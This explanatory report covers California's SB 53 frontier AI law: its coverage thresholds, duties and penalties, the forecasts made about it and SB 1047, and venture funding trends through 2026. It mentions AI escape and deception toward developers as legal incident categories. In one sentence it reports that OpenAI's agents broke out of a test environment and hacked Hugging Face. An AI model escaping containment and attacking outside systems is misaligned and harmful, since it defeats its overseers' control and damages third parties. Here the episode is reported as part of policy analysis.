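# AI investment and developer behavior in California after SB 53

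## What does SB 53 require, and of whom?

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) addresses the risk that the most advanced AI models could cause mass casualties or enormous damage. It was the first US state law enacted for that purpose. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on September 29, 2025, and it took effect on January 1, 2026. SB 53 requires the largest AI developers to publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks, and to report certain serious incidents to the state.

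SB 53 was California's second attempt at a frontier AI law. In September 2024 Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a stricter bill also written by State Senator Scott Wiener. He then commissioned a working group of academics and policy experts, whose June 2025 report favored transparency, incident reporting and whistleblower protection. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), a bill analysis written eighteen days before the signing, called the new bill "much narrower than its predecessor". Opponents of California's frontier AI bills had warned of lost investment, departing companies and slower development. How plausible those warnings are for SB 53 depends on which companies it covers and how much it requires of them.

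### The two thresholds

The first threshold is the amount of computing used to train a model. California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), the enacted text, defines a frontier model as a general-purpose AI model trained with more than 10^26 operations, or individual arithmetic steps. The count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer. A "frontier developer" is anyone who has trained such a model, or who has begun training one and intends to use that much computing, so duties can apply before the model is finished.

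Under the second threshold, a frontier developer becomes a "large frontier developer" if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. Affiliates are companies that control the developer, that it controls, or that share a controlling owner with it. A frontier research lab with no sales of its own therefore counts as large if its affiliates' combined revenue was above $500 million. A developer that first passes $500 million during 2026 becomes large in 2027.

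Most of SB 53 applies only to companies that exceed both the computing and revenue thresholds. Companies that exceed only the computing threshold have lighter duties. A company that exceeds only the revenue threshold, such as a bank with $50 billion in revenue that just buys access to a chatbot, has no duties under the law.

| Provision | Frontier developer, $500 million or less | Large frontier developer |
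|---|---|---|
| Publish and follow a frontier AI framework | No | Yes |
| Publish a transparency report with each new model | Basic facts | Basic facts and risk assessments |
| Report critical safety incidents | Yes | Yes |
| Send the state summaries of risk from internal use | No | Yes |
| Not silence or punish covered employees | Yes | Yes |
| Run an anonymous internal reporting channel | No | Yes |
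| Make no materially false statements | About catastrophic risk | Also about its own framework |
| Civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation | No | Yes |

It is uncertain which companies exceed both thresholds. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* puts the number at five to eight and names OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. But it also states that no current model meets the computing threshold, in which case the law would reach only companies that had begun training a larger one. *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law* (Singer and Phillips-Robins, 2025) reports that outside analysts thought a few models, including recent ones from OpenAI and xAI, had already crossed that threshold, and that other major labs would cross it soon. This second account is more believable because the two Brookings statements are hard to reconcile.

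There is little doubt that the five companies Brookings names meet SB 53's revenue threshold. It is less certain that they meet the computing threshold, because the law does not require developers to disclose how much computing they used and sets up no public register of covered companies. As late as November 2026, *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) listed which companies should be subject to such policies among the design choices California faces in putting the law into practice. Treating those five and xAI as the covered group is reasonable, but it is an inference from outside estimates.

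The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade associations criticized the thresholds, arguing that a company's size is a poor guide to danger and citing the Chinese company DeepSeek. Newsom's own working group had also cautioned against thresholds based on a developer's size. Singer and Phillips-Robins noted that DeepSeek's latest models also fell below the computing threshold in 2025, although US government testing had found them far more vulnerable to hijacking than comparable models from OpenAI and Anthropic. According to Brookings, some observers also worry that companies will keep their training runs or revenue just under the limits.

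The definitions do not mention location, so a frontier developer that moved its headquarters to Texas would still meet the statutory definition.

### The framework

Most of the duties refer to "catastrophic risk", which the law defines narrowly. It is a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight; or escaping the control of its developer or user. The definition does not cover biased decisions, lost jobs or falling share prices.

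A large frontier developer must write, publish and comply with a frontier AI framework describing how it approaches ten matters:

- building national and international standards and industry best practice into the framework
- setting and assessing thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk
- applying mitigations based on those assessments
- reviewing assessments and mitigations before it deploys a model or uses it extensively in-house
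- using third parties to assess risks and mitigations
- updating the framework, and deciding when a modified model needs fresh disclosure
- securing unreleased model weights, the trained parameters that make up a model
- identifying and responding to critical safety incidents
- internal governance to make sure all this happens
- managing catastrophic risk from its own internal use, including the risk of a model circumventing oversight

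The Legislature chose the topics the document must cover, but each developer decides what capability counts as dangerous and what safeguard is enough. The developer must then comply with what it publishes, and breaking a published commitment violates state law. This gives a cautious company some reason to commit to less.

The developer must review its framework at least once a year and update it as appropriate. If it makes a material modification, it must publish the new version and a justification for the change within 30 days. The act does not define "material."

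### Reports to the public and to the state

A frontier developer must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an existing one. Deploying means making the model available to a third party, unless the main purpose is development or evaluation. Every report must give the developer's website, a way to contact the developer, and the model's release date, supported languages, types of output, intended uses and general restrictions on use. A large frontier developer must also summarize its catastrophic risk assessments and their results, the extent to which outside evaluators took part, and the other steps it took under its framework. A developer can meet this requirement with a system card, the technical document that many developers already release with a model, if the card contains this information.

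Developers may redact these public documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe what kind of material they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full version for five years.

Incident reports go to the California Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES). California Legislature defined four kinds of critical safety incident:

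- unauthorized access to, modification of or theft of a frontier model's weights that results in death or bodily injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized
- loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury
- a frontier model's use of deception against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk

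Only the last can occur without anyone or anything being harmed, so the bar is high. OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, but the state's position was that the episode did not meet that bar, according to Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*.

A frontier developer of any size must report a critical safety incident to Cal OES within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours, which may be the police or another public safety agency rather than Cal OES. Members of the public can also file reports, although Cal OES need not review them. Cal OES may designate federal reporting rules that are at least substantially equivalent, which developers could then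 follow instead.

Large developers must also send Cal OES a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, including models that may never be released. They must do this every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that they communicate to Cal OES. These summaries and the incident reports are exempt from California's public records law, so journalists and researchers cannot use that law to obtain them.

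### Employees and false statements

The whistleblower rules protect "covered employees", those whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. A frontier developer may not stop them from telling the Attorney General, a federal authority or a responsible person inside the company about a violation of the act or a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. Retaliation is unlawful, and an employee who wins a suit over it can recover attorney's fees. Once the employee shows that the disclosure contributed to the employer's action, the employer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same anyway.

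Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel, give each person who uses it monthly updates, and share the disclosures with officers and directors every quarter. The enacted text covers only employees. Late amendments removed contractors, though the Future of Privacy Forum's explainer, *California's SB 53*, lists them as protected. An outside tester hired to probe a lab's model would have to rely on other laws for protection.

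No frontier developer may make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk. For large developers, the ban also covers statements about whether they are following their own framework. A statement that was reasonable and made in good faith is not a violation.

### Penalties, and what the law leaves out

A large frontier developer faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, if it fails to publish or send a required document, makes a banned statement, fails to report an incident or departs from its framework. Only the Attorney General can sue for the penalty. The maximum for one violation is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company that barely qualifies as large. The act does not explain how to count violations, so total exposure for a long-running breach is unclear. Trade groups had asked for at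 least 60 days to correct a failing before any penalty, but did not get it. Smaller frontier developers must report incidents and publish transparency reports, but the penalty section does not apply to them.

SB 53 does not require a license or state approval to train or release a model. It does not require developers to build in a way to shut a model down, and it creates no new liability for harm that a model causes, though existing liability law still applies. Audits are also voluntary. A company's framework must describe its approach to third-party assessment, but the company could comply by disclosing that outsiders played little part. An earlier draft would have required independent audits from 2030. In September 2026, Newsom signed two more bills about AI auditors, SB 813 and AB 1405. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) describes them as setting criteria for independent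 verification organizations and creating a state registry by 2029. The bills govern who may carry out audits but do not add an audit requirement to SB 53.

SB 1047 would have gone much further than SB 53. It applied the same 10^26 threshold, along with a training cost of over $100 million. Developers would have needed safety protocols and the ability to fully shut down a model before they began training it. They could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and they would have had to hire outside auditors every year and report safety incidents within 72 hours. A new state board would have overseen the system. If a model caused death, injury or property damage, penalties could have reached 10% of the cost of the computing used to train it, or 30% for repeat offenses. Cloud computing companies would have had to check whether customers meant to train a covered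 model. Apart from the 10^26 threshold, SB 53 contains none of these provisions, so predictions about SB 1047 do not necessarily apply to it.

### The dates that limit the evidence

Companies and investors could react to SB 53's final terms from its signing on September 29, 2025, but its duties took effect only on January 1, 2026. The record up to December 2026 therefore covers a little over fourteen months since signing and about eleven months with the duties in force.

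The state's own findings come later still. The California Department of Technology must recommend by January 1, 2027 whether to change the definitions of frontier model, frontier developer and large frontier developer, though only the Legislature can make the changes. The department's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page set June 1, 2026 as the deadline for public input. Cal OES must report annually on incidents, and the Attorney General on whistleblower complaints, "beginning January 1, 2027". National Law Review's *California's SB 53* (2026) treats that date as a deadline for both, but the statutory wording is looser. Both reports will contain only anonymized, aggregated information. For 2026, evidence about compliance therefore has to come mostly from what companies published and what outsiders noticed.

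### A startup that fine-tunes someone else's model

Suppose a San Francisco startup with $20 million in revenue takes a model that another company trained with 3 × 10^26 operations and uses another 10^22 operations to fine-tune it for legal work. The result may well be a frontier model, because the count for a model includes the original training run. But whether the startup is a frontier developer depends on how much computing it has used or intends to use itself, and it used one ten-thousandth of the threshold. It is therefore not a frontier developer, and the duties above to have a framework, transparency reports, incident reports and a whistleblower channel do not apply to it.

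If the startup raises enough money to train its own model with more than 10^26 operations, it must file the basic transparency report and incident reports. It also must not retaliate against covered employees, must notify them of their rights, and must not mislead anyone about catastrophic risk. If its revenue is still $20 million, it needs no framework and faces no civil penalty under the act. If a company with $10 billion in revenue then buys control of the startup, their combined revenue makes it a large frontier developer, and all of the act's requirements apply. A venture fund that takes a minority stake without control does not change the startup's status.

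The original developer's position is less clear. Trade groups wanted the law to state that a developer's obligations stop once an unaffiliated company has substantially modified its model, but the enacted text has no such clause. If the legal tool were involved in a critical safety incident, the original developer would have to decide whether the incident concerned one of "its" frontier models. Customers or investors might still ask the startup about its safety practices, as Brookings expects, but those would be commercial demands.

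## What harms were predicted, and for which bill?

Opponents of California's frontier AI bills predicted the most serious harms from SB 1047, which never became law. They predicted less harm from SB 53, and several were responding to a summer 2025 draft that the Legislature softened before passing it. To judge a prediction fairly, readers therefore need to know which text its author had read.

### Predictions about SB 1047

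In a letter to the Assembly Appropriations Committee, the National Venture Capital Association (NVCA, 2024), which represents startup investors, predicted "a chilling effect on AI research and development" in California and across the country. It reasoned that compliance takes a larger share of a small team's time, so some startups would move to places with lighter rules. It also warned that "even a slight migration" could hurt state revenue, because California relies heavily on capital gains taxes. As a baseline, NVCA reported that more than 4,200 California AI startups had raised $159 billion since 2020, including $31 billion in 2024 up to early August.

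NVCA objected strongly to a duty to rule out any "hazardous capability" in a model. That wording probably came from an older draft of SB 1047, because four days before NVCA objected, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (2024) had quoted a softer standard from the bill, "reasonable assurance" against unreasonable risk. Part of NVCA's forecast may therefore not have applied even to the version of SB 1047 then before the Assembly.

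Andreessen Horowitz predicted that SB 1047 would hinder investment. It argued that having to certify a model's risks under penalty of perjury would make company officers cautious, and that startups would need expensive outside lawyers. The firm also expected developers to work outside California rather than build in the required shutdown switch, which it said hackers could exploit. It cited Apple and Meta as a precedent because both had recently announced that they would withhold AI products from the European Union over its rules. It also predicted that the number of models covered by the bill would "likely at least triple within the year".

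The trade association Chamber of Progress (2024) focused on liability under SB 1047. Developers would have to certify a model's safety before training it and would be liable for what other people later did with it. The group wrote that this provision alone "stands to bring covered model development to a halt". It also expected fewer new companies to train their own models. Its campaign page, *SB 1047 Pushes Tech Innovation out of CA*, added that companies would leave the state and take their tax revenue with them.

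OpenAI (2024) predicted that engineers and entrepreneurs would leave the state. It also repeated a warning from Representative Zoe Lofgren of California that companies might incorporate elsewhere or "simply not release models in California". Founders backed by the startup accelerator Y Combinator likewise expected developers to move, according to ITPro's *Lawmakers and startups lock horns over California AI legislation*. NetChoice (2024) and seven other groups argued in a joint letter that the bill's ambiguity would discourage investment. As an example, they cited its use of average cloud computing prices to decide which models it covered, even though large customers negotiate private discounts.

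The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li made a narrower prediction. CalChamber (2024) reported that she thought SB 1047's restrictions on open-source development would be a "death knell" for academic AI, because students and researchers depend on models that others release. Li later co-led the working group whose report shaped SB 53, so her prediction should not be read as applying to all frontier AI laws.

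### How the Legislature narrowed SB 53

SB 53 dealt mainly with whistleblowers and a public computing cluster until July 2025, when Wiener announced amendments that added the disclosure rules. Encode AI (2025), one of the bill's sponsors, welcomed them as a "trust-but-verify" approach. A week later the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) added annual independent audits from 2030 and a revenue threshold of $100 million to spare small startups.

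The September 5 text weakened the bill. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection wrote in its September analysis that the changes were meant "to address opposition concerns". Winshell (2025), in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, attributed the weakening to tech industry lobbying.

| Earlier 2025 drafts | September 5 text |
|---|---|
| Annual independent audits from 2030 | No required audits |
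| Revenue threshold of $100 million | Revenue threshold of $500 million |
| Maximum penalty of $10 million | Maximum penalty of $1 million |
| Developers publish assessments of risk from internal use | Developers send confidential summaries to Cal OES |
| Theft of model weights always counts as a critical safety incident | Theft counts only if it results in death or injury |
| Contractors have whistleblower protection | Only employees have it |
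| The Attorney General can redefine who is covered | The Department of Technology can only recommend changes |

Trade groups had asked for several of these changes. In July, a coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce (CalChamber) had objected to the Attorney General's power, the treatment of contractors and how much detail developers would have to publish. The committee cautioned that some groups might not have had time to update their positions after the September amendments, so its list of opponents does not reliably show who opposed the final text.

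### What opponents predicted for SB 53

Chamber of Progress opposed the July draft, arguing that the definition of catastrophic risk was so vague that it "could push critical AI development efforts out of state or abroad", and that publishing detailed reports might discourage responsible companies from operating in California. It also criticized a $100 million threshold for computing costs, but the July 8 text had no such threshold and measured computing in operations. An analyst writing for the group called the bill a "compliance minefield", according to Semafor's *How California’s AI safety proposal could pose more risks*.

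On August 12 the Consumer Technology Association (CTA, 2025) asked Newsom to veto five AI bills if they reached him in their current form: AB 1018, AB 853, SB 7, SB 53 and SB 503. CTA wrote that the new audit requirement in SB 53 would create an "unworkable compliance regime that would drive innovation out of California". Within four weeks the Legislature had removed that requirement, which was the stated reason for CTA's strongest forecast. CTA also predicted that enacting any one of the five bills would probably lower California's place in the US Innovation Scorecard, CTA's ranking of states.

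In September, CalChamber, the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) and TechNet wrote jointly about a text close to the final law. They opposed it unless the Legislature amended it further, and predicted four kinds of harm:

- The revenue threshold would impose costs on responsible large developers while missing dangerous models from small ones.
- If the law did not settle who answers for a modified model, "accountability will be muddled and innovation chilled".
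- The reporting rules would put trade secrets and security at risk. The groups called summaries every three months unnecessary, and warned that criminals or foreign adversaries might obtain them from Cal OES.
- Companies acting in good faith could face $1 million fines for paperwork errors, and might have to report incidents before they had all the facts.

The letter, as the committee reproduced it, contains predictions about cost and confusion. It contains no forecast that companies would leave, as was predicted in 2024, or that investment would fall.

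OpenAI's warning is harder to connect to SB 53 because the letter containing it, *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance* (Lehane, 2025), never names the bill. Chris Lehane, the company's chief global affairs officer, asked Newsom to treat developers as compliant with state law if they signed the EU's code of practice or a safety agreement with a relevant federal agency. He warned against a liability regime that would push small developers out of the state, and against a "California Environmental Quality Act (CEQA) for AI innovation" that could leave California behind other states. Builders often blame CEQA, an environmental review law, for delays. SB 53 does not closely match what he described, because its civil penalties apply only to large frontier developers and smaller companies are exempt from most of its duties. When OpenAI published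 the letter, it warned more generally that a patchwork of state rules "could slow innovation without improving safety" (OpenAI, 2025). Lehane later took a more favorable view of California's law, listing it in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* (Lehane, 2026) among those moving the country toward a common baseline.

Before the signing, Andreessen Horowitz objected mainly on constitutional grounds. Its executives argued that many state AI bills risked violating limits on how states can regulate interstate commerce, according to *California lawmakers pass AI safety bill SB 53*. Collin McCune, the firm's head of government affairs, warned that SB 53 "risks squeezing out startups, slowing innovation, and entrenching the biggest players" (quoted in Project Liberty, 2025). American Innovators Network, a startup lobby group, feared that regulating models state by state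 would lead to fifty different compliance regimes (*“Little Tech” Responds to Governor Newsom Signing SB 53 Into Law*, 2025).

### What supporters predicted

Anthropic (2025) made the most specific predictions in favor of SB 53, which it endorsed three weeks before the signing. It said the bill would "formalize practices" that it and many other frontier companies already followed, and named OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft as having similar approaches. It also argued that, without the law, competition could lead developers to cut back their safety and disclosure programs.

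If Anthropic was right about existing practice, the law should have cost these companies little and changed little in what they published. Most of its benefit would then come from preventing later cutbacks in disclosure. That is hard to test, because companies that kept disclosing might have done so without the law. A clear cutback by a covered company would count against the prediction.

The Office of Senator Scott Wiener similarly claimed that SB 53 would turn voluntary commitments by companies such as Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic into common requirements. Neither Wiener's list nor Anthropic's includes xAI, so the claim about existing practice is weaker evidence of what the law would require of xAI. The Secure AI Project, another sponsor, predicted no burden on smaller companies and a minimal one on large companies, although it was writing about the July draft.

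In *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025), the Office of the Governor of California described a law that would both boost innovation and protect public safety. Meta called it "a positive step", as quoted in KQED's *Newsom Signs California AI Transparency Bill Tailored to Meet Tech Industry Tastes*. The Economic Security Project, whose California branch was a sponsor of the bill, expected CalCompute, the planned public computing cluster, to "democratize access" for startups and researchers. The act requires only a plan for CalCompute by January 1, 2027, and that requirement depends on the Legislature providing money.

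### The predictions as tests

Almost none of the predictions included a date, so for SB 53 the table below uses December 2026 unless a prediction implies another date. That is early for effects on where people start companies, but late enough to see whether developers withheld models or moved. The observable outcomes in the table are also interpretations, since few of the original statements specified one.

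| Who | Text | What would happen if the prediction were true | By when |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVCA | SB 1047 | AI startups leave California at a higher rate and state tax revenue suffers | Never applied: vetoed |
| Chamber of Progress | SB 1047 | Developers stop training covered models, and fewer newcomers train their own | Never applied: vetoed |
| OpenAI | SB 1047 | Engineers and founders leave, and companies withhold models from Californians | Never applied: vetoed |
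| Andreessen Horowitz | SB 1047 | The number of models above the computing threshold at least triples | End of 2024 or August 2025 |
| Chamber of Progress | SB 53, July draft | Developers move frontier research or training elsewhere because of the disclosure rules | December 2026, for the rules that survived |
| Consumer Technology Association | SB 53, July draft | California falls in the group's scorecard | First edition that scores AI laws |
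| CalChamber, CCIA and TechNet | SB 53, September text | Developers restrict modification of their models to avoid responsibility for other companies' changes | December 2026 |
| CalChamber, CCIA and TechNet | SB 53, September text | The state fines a company for a technical error made in good faith | December 2026 |
| Lehane | State rules in general | California loses its lead over other states in AI investment | December 2026 |
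| McCune, quoted by Project Liberty | SB 53, final text | California forms fewer AI startups relative to other states, and large developers gain market share | December 2026 |
| Anthropic | SB 53, September text | Covered companies change little in order to comply | January 2026 |
| Anthropic | SB 53, September text | No covered company cuts back its safety disclosures | December 2026 |
| Economic Security Project | SB 53, final text | Startups and researchers receive computing time from CalCompute | After January 2027, if funded |

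Andreessen Horowitz counted three existing models above 3 × 10^25 operations, so its forecast implies at least nine such models. But SB 1047 used that threshold for fine-tuning a model the bill already covered. Its threshold for training a new model was 10^26 operations, which gives a different count. The forecast can be checked despite the veto because it depends on how fast computing use grew.

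CTA's scorecard is a poor test, though its result will be easy to read. CTA decides what the scorecard measures and announced in advance that these bills would count against California. Newsom also signed AB 853, another of CTA's five bills, according to *California Builds AI Regulatory Regime*. A lower ranking could therefore reflect AB 853, SB 53 or CTA's scoring rules.

### Why SB 53 cannot refute a forecast about SB 1047

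NVCA predicted that startups would leave if SB 1047 became law. Newsom vetoed the bill, so nobody can observe whether they would have. Even if AI investment in California doubled after SB 53, that would not show whether NVCA was right about SB 1047, because developers never had to meet that bill's requirements to certify risks under penalty of perjury, build in a shutdown capability and hire auditors.

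Some of the 2024 arguments partly apply to SB 53. Andreessen Horowitz worried that SB 1047 would add to California's reputation as a hard place to do business, and any frontier AI law might do that. If companies stayed after SB 53, this would be weak evidence against the reputational argument, but not against the forecast as a whole. Departures caused by SB 53 would be more informative, because if a light disclosure law drove companies away, a stricter one probably would have too.

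The same reasoning applies to predictions about the July draft of SB 53. CTA expected audits to drive innovation away, but the final law doesn't require them. Chamber of Progress's forecast is easier to test against the final law, which kept narrower versions of the transparency reports and the definition of catastrophic risk.

### Forecasts too vague to test

McCune said SB 53 "risks" squeezing out startups, so if startups flourish, he can say that the risk did not materialize. His forecast also lacks a mechanism. Nearly all startups are below the computing threshold and have no duties under the act, so any effect would have to be indirect, for example if investors expected a young company to grow large enough for the law to cover it. The market share of large developers is measurable, but rising training costs could increase it even without the law.

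The prediction of "slowing innovation" is hard to test because we cannot observe how fast developers would have moved without SB 53. They could release models faster in 2026 than in 2025 and still be slower than they would have been without the law. Newsom's forecast of more innovation is hard to test for the same reason. The American Innovators Network feared fifty compliance regimes, but that outcome depends mostly on what other states do, so California's record alone cannot confirm or refute the prediction.

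The trade groups' security warning is precise enough to test in principle, because a theft of risk summaries from Cal OES would confirm it. But the state might not discover or disclose such a theft, so the lack of a reported breach is only weak evidence that the summaries are safe.

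## Did AI funding and company formation in California fall?

Venture funding in California did not fall after SB 53, and in 2026 it reached a record both in dollars and as a share of the US total. Companies based in the state raised about $366 billion between January 1 and August 20, 2026, nearly twice California's previous record for a full year. Foley's *California's $366 Billion Venture Capital Boom*, a law firm's summary of PitchBook data reported by The Wall Street Journal, put this at more than three times what companies in the other 49 states raised together. California's share of US venture capital dollars was therefore above 75%, up from 54.2% in 2024, the last full year before the law.

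A few very large AI companies account for most of that rise. California's share of the number of US venture deals is a better guide to ordinary startups because it counts a $2 million round and a $100 billion round equally. That share barely changed, from 31.7% in 2024 to 31.5% in 2025. There is less evidence on smaller companies in 2026, and even less on how many companies founders started in California.

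### How the databases count

Most of these figures come from PitchBook, a financial data company that publishes a quarterly report with NVCA, the trade association that predicted startups would leave if SB 1047 passed. The *Q2 2026 PitchBook-NVCA Venture Monitor* (2026) defines a deal as an equity investment from an outside source in a startup with its headquarters in the US. The investor may be a venture firm, a corporation or a wealthy individual. PitchBook includes rounds that mix debt and equity, but leaves out debt-only rounds and the money startups get for joining an accelerator.

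Funding rounds are counted where a company has its headquarters, so if a company moved its head office from San Francisco to Austin, its next round would not count toward California's total, even if its engineers stayed behind. The quarterly reports also divide the country by metropolitan area rather than by state. They list the Bay Area and Los Angeles but not San Diego or Sacramento, so the sum of the two listed areas is a minimum for California.

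Crunchbase, a rival database, counted less AI funding than PitchBook. Its 2025 total was $211 billion worldwide, of which 79%, or about $167 billion, went to US companies, according to The AI Economy's *Half of All VC Dollars Went to AI in 2025*. PitchBook counted $209 billion for the US alone. The reason for the gap is unclear because The AI Economy's summary does not define an AI company. Crunchbase also found that the Bay Area received 60% of the world's AI funding, which implies about 76% of US AI funding. The 60% figure matches California's share of all US venture capital only by coincidence.

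Totals from other databases differ too. For the third quarter of 2026, the accounting firm KPMG put venture funding at $170.9 billion, according to Financial News' *AI megadeals drive venture capital to $170.9bn in third quarter* (2026). The research company CB Insights put global funding at $187.2 billion, according to *Мировой венчур пошел на рекорд* (2026) in the Russian newspaper Kommersant. Comparing one company's 2025 figure with another's 2026 figure could therefore show a rise or fall that never happened.

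PitchBook also revises its numbers, which may explain why sources put California's share of US venture dollars in 2025 at either 60% or 62%. Axios reported 62% from the PitchBook-NVCA data. NVCA (2026) later reported $191.2 billion out of $320 billion in its yearbook, which is 60%. PitchBook first estimated that the 2025 total was $18.8 billion below the 2021 total, according to GamesBeat's *Global VC deals grew in 2025, thanks to AI investments*. That implies a national total of about $340 billion, and 62% of it would be $211 billion for California. Both totals then fell by about $20 billion. PitchBook may have removed one or two very large Californian rounds from 2025, perhaps because they closed in 2026. This is only an inference from the arithmetic, but if it is correct, removing those rounds lowered the state's share for the year by two percentage points.

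### Before the signing, before the effective date, and after

The table uses PitchBook data throughout. Figures marked "at least" cover only the Bay Area and Los Angeles.

| Period | US venture capital | California dollar share | California deal share | US AI funding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $166 billion | 46.9% | 29.1% | $71 billion |
| 2024 | $215 billion | 54.2% | 31.7% | $116 billion |
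| 2025 | $319 billion | 60% to 62% | 31.5% | $209 billion |
| First quarter of 2026 | $267 billion | At least 84% | Unclear | $237 billion |
| Second quarter of 2026 | $144 billion | At least 75% | At least 27% | $119 billion |

California's dollar share was already rising before Newsom signed SB 53, and it kept rising afterward. Axios reported a dollar share of 47.2% in 2015, almost the same as in 2023, so nearly all of the past decade's gain came in 2024 and later. California's deal share was 32.5% in 2015 and has stayed within about 3.5 percentage points of that in each year Axios reported. New York came second in 2025 with 13.3% of deals, while Massachusetts and Texas each had less than 6%.

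The period between signing and effect is the hardest to isolate because it is a single quarter, the last of 2025, and the state figures above are annual. Nationally, AI companies took 64% of US venture dollars in the third quarter of 2025, a record at the time, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI delivers record share of venture deal value in third quarter* (2025). In the fourth quarter, when investors already knew the law's final terms, they completed more US deals than in any quarter since early 2022, according to GamesBeat. If they became wary of California in those months, they did so without slowing their dealmaking nationally.

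Bay Area figures are more comparable over time because PitchBook reports the same metropolitan area throughout. Bay Area companies raised $492 billion from the start of 2025 to June 2026. Subtracting the two 2026 quarters leaves about $172 billion for 2025, or 54% of the US total. The Bay Area's share rose to 83% in the first quarter of 2026 and fell to 69% in the second.

These results count against a 2025 warning from Chris Lehane of OpenAI, who suggested that the wrong kind of state regulation could leave California behind other states. Companies in Texas, often named as the alternative, raised $12.8 billion in 2025 according to NVCA, about one-fifteenth of California's total.

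### What one round does to the share

California's $191.2 billion in 2025 was 60% of the national total, which implies a total of about $319 billion. San Francisco-based OpenAI raised $40 billion of California's amount in a single round. Without that round, California's share would have been 54% ($151.2 billion of about $279 billion). The six-point difference is about the same as the state's entire gain in share over 2024. This comparison slightly understates the underlying growth because it excludes OpenAI's round from 2025 but leaves the large rounds in 2024.

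The exercise assumes that PitchBook recorded all $40 billion of OpenAI's round in 2025. A breakdown of PitchBook's 2025 AI data by the bank MUFG lists the round at $40 billion, out of a global AI total of $244 billion. NVCA's yearbook is harder to reconcile with this, because it states that OpenAI, CoreWeave, xAI, Anthropic and Databricks together raised "nearly $60 billion". OpenAI's $40 billion and a $13 billion round by Anthropic would leave less than $7 billion for the other three, which looks too low. MUFG's figure is more specific and probably right. If PitchBook had recorded only half of OpenAI's round in 2025, removing that half would lower California's share to 57% instead.

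Large rounds mattered even more in 2026. The *Q1 2026 PitchBook-NVCA Venture Monitor* (2026) reported that five companies raised $195.6 billion of the first quarter's $267.2 billion. The five were OpenAI (with a $122 billion round), Anthropic, xAI, Waymo and Databricks. PitchBook lists all of them except xAI in the Bay Area, and Crunchbase lists xAI there too. In the second quarter, Anthropic raised another $65 billion, close to half of the national total.

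| Area and period | Rounds removed | Dollar share before | Dollar share after |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, 2025 | OpenAI, $40 billion | 60% | 54% |
| California, 2025 | OpenAI and Anthropic, $53 billion | 60% | 52% |
| Bay Area and Los Angeles, first quarter of 2026 | The five largest, $196 billion | 84% | 41% |
| Bay Area and Los Angeles, second quarter of 2026 | Anthropic, $65 billion | 75% | 54% |
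| Bay Area and Los Angeles, first half of 2026 | OpenAI and Anthropic, $217 billion | 80% | 59% |
| Bay Area and Los Angeles, first half of 2026 | The same, plus xAI, Waymo and Databricks, $261 billion | 80% | 47% |

The fairest comparison excludes OpenAI and Anthropic from both years. On that basis, California had 52% of US venture dollars in 2025, and the Bay Area and Los Angeles alone had 59% in the first half of 2026. The 59% figure depends on an estimate of $30 billion for Anthropic's first-quarter round, based on the $95 billion that CB Insights recorded for the company over nine months. The 41% and 47% figures exclude more of California's largest rounds than the 2025 figure does, so they don't show a decline from 2025.

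Dollar amounts avoid that problem. Excluding all six rounds, companies in the Bay Area and Los Angeles raised about $72 billion in the first half of 2026. The whole state raised $138 billion in all of 2025, excluding OpenAI's and Anthropic's large rounds. Funding below the very top therefore continued at about the same pace, even though the 2026 figure excludes more of the big companies and covers only those two regions.

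Almost all of the growth came from megadeals, single rounds of $100 million or more, which made up 87.5% of venture dollars nationally in the first half of 2026. Funding from smaller deals stayed roughly flat, at about $94 billion in 2024, $106 billion in 2025 and $51 billion in the first half of 2026. Crunchbase found a similar concentration in the Bay Area in 2025, when 92 companies that raised such rounds received $113 billion of the region's $126 billion in AI funding.

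The headline totals are also an imprecise measure of new investment decisions. PitchBook and NVCA's second-quarter report noted that investors had committed $15 billion of Anthropic's $65 billion round earlier. NVCA estimated that about 30% of AI capital in 2025 was circular, meaning that cloud computing companies invested in AI developers that then spent money on those companies' services. A record quarter can therefore include decisions made months before, and some of the money may reflect supply deals more than confidence in California.

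### The second half of 2026

US funding fell in the third quarter, but estimates of the drop differ. *Rocket fuel* (Bishop, 2026) reported a 40% drop from the second quarter. *Global Venture Funding Hit $698B Through Q3 as Deal Count Fell 23%* (Dominguez, 2026) reported that US companies had raised $515.8 billion by the end of September, with 82.7% going to AI. Subtracting PitchBook's first-half total leaves $103 billion for the third quarter, a drop of about 29%. PitchBook probably revised its second-quarter figure upward. If its first-quarter figure stayed the same, a 40% drop implies about $93 billion for the third quarter. Both estimates are above the 2025 average of $80 billion a quarter.

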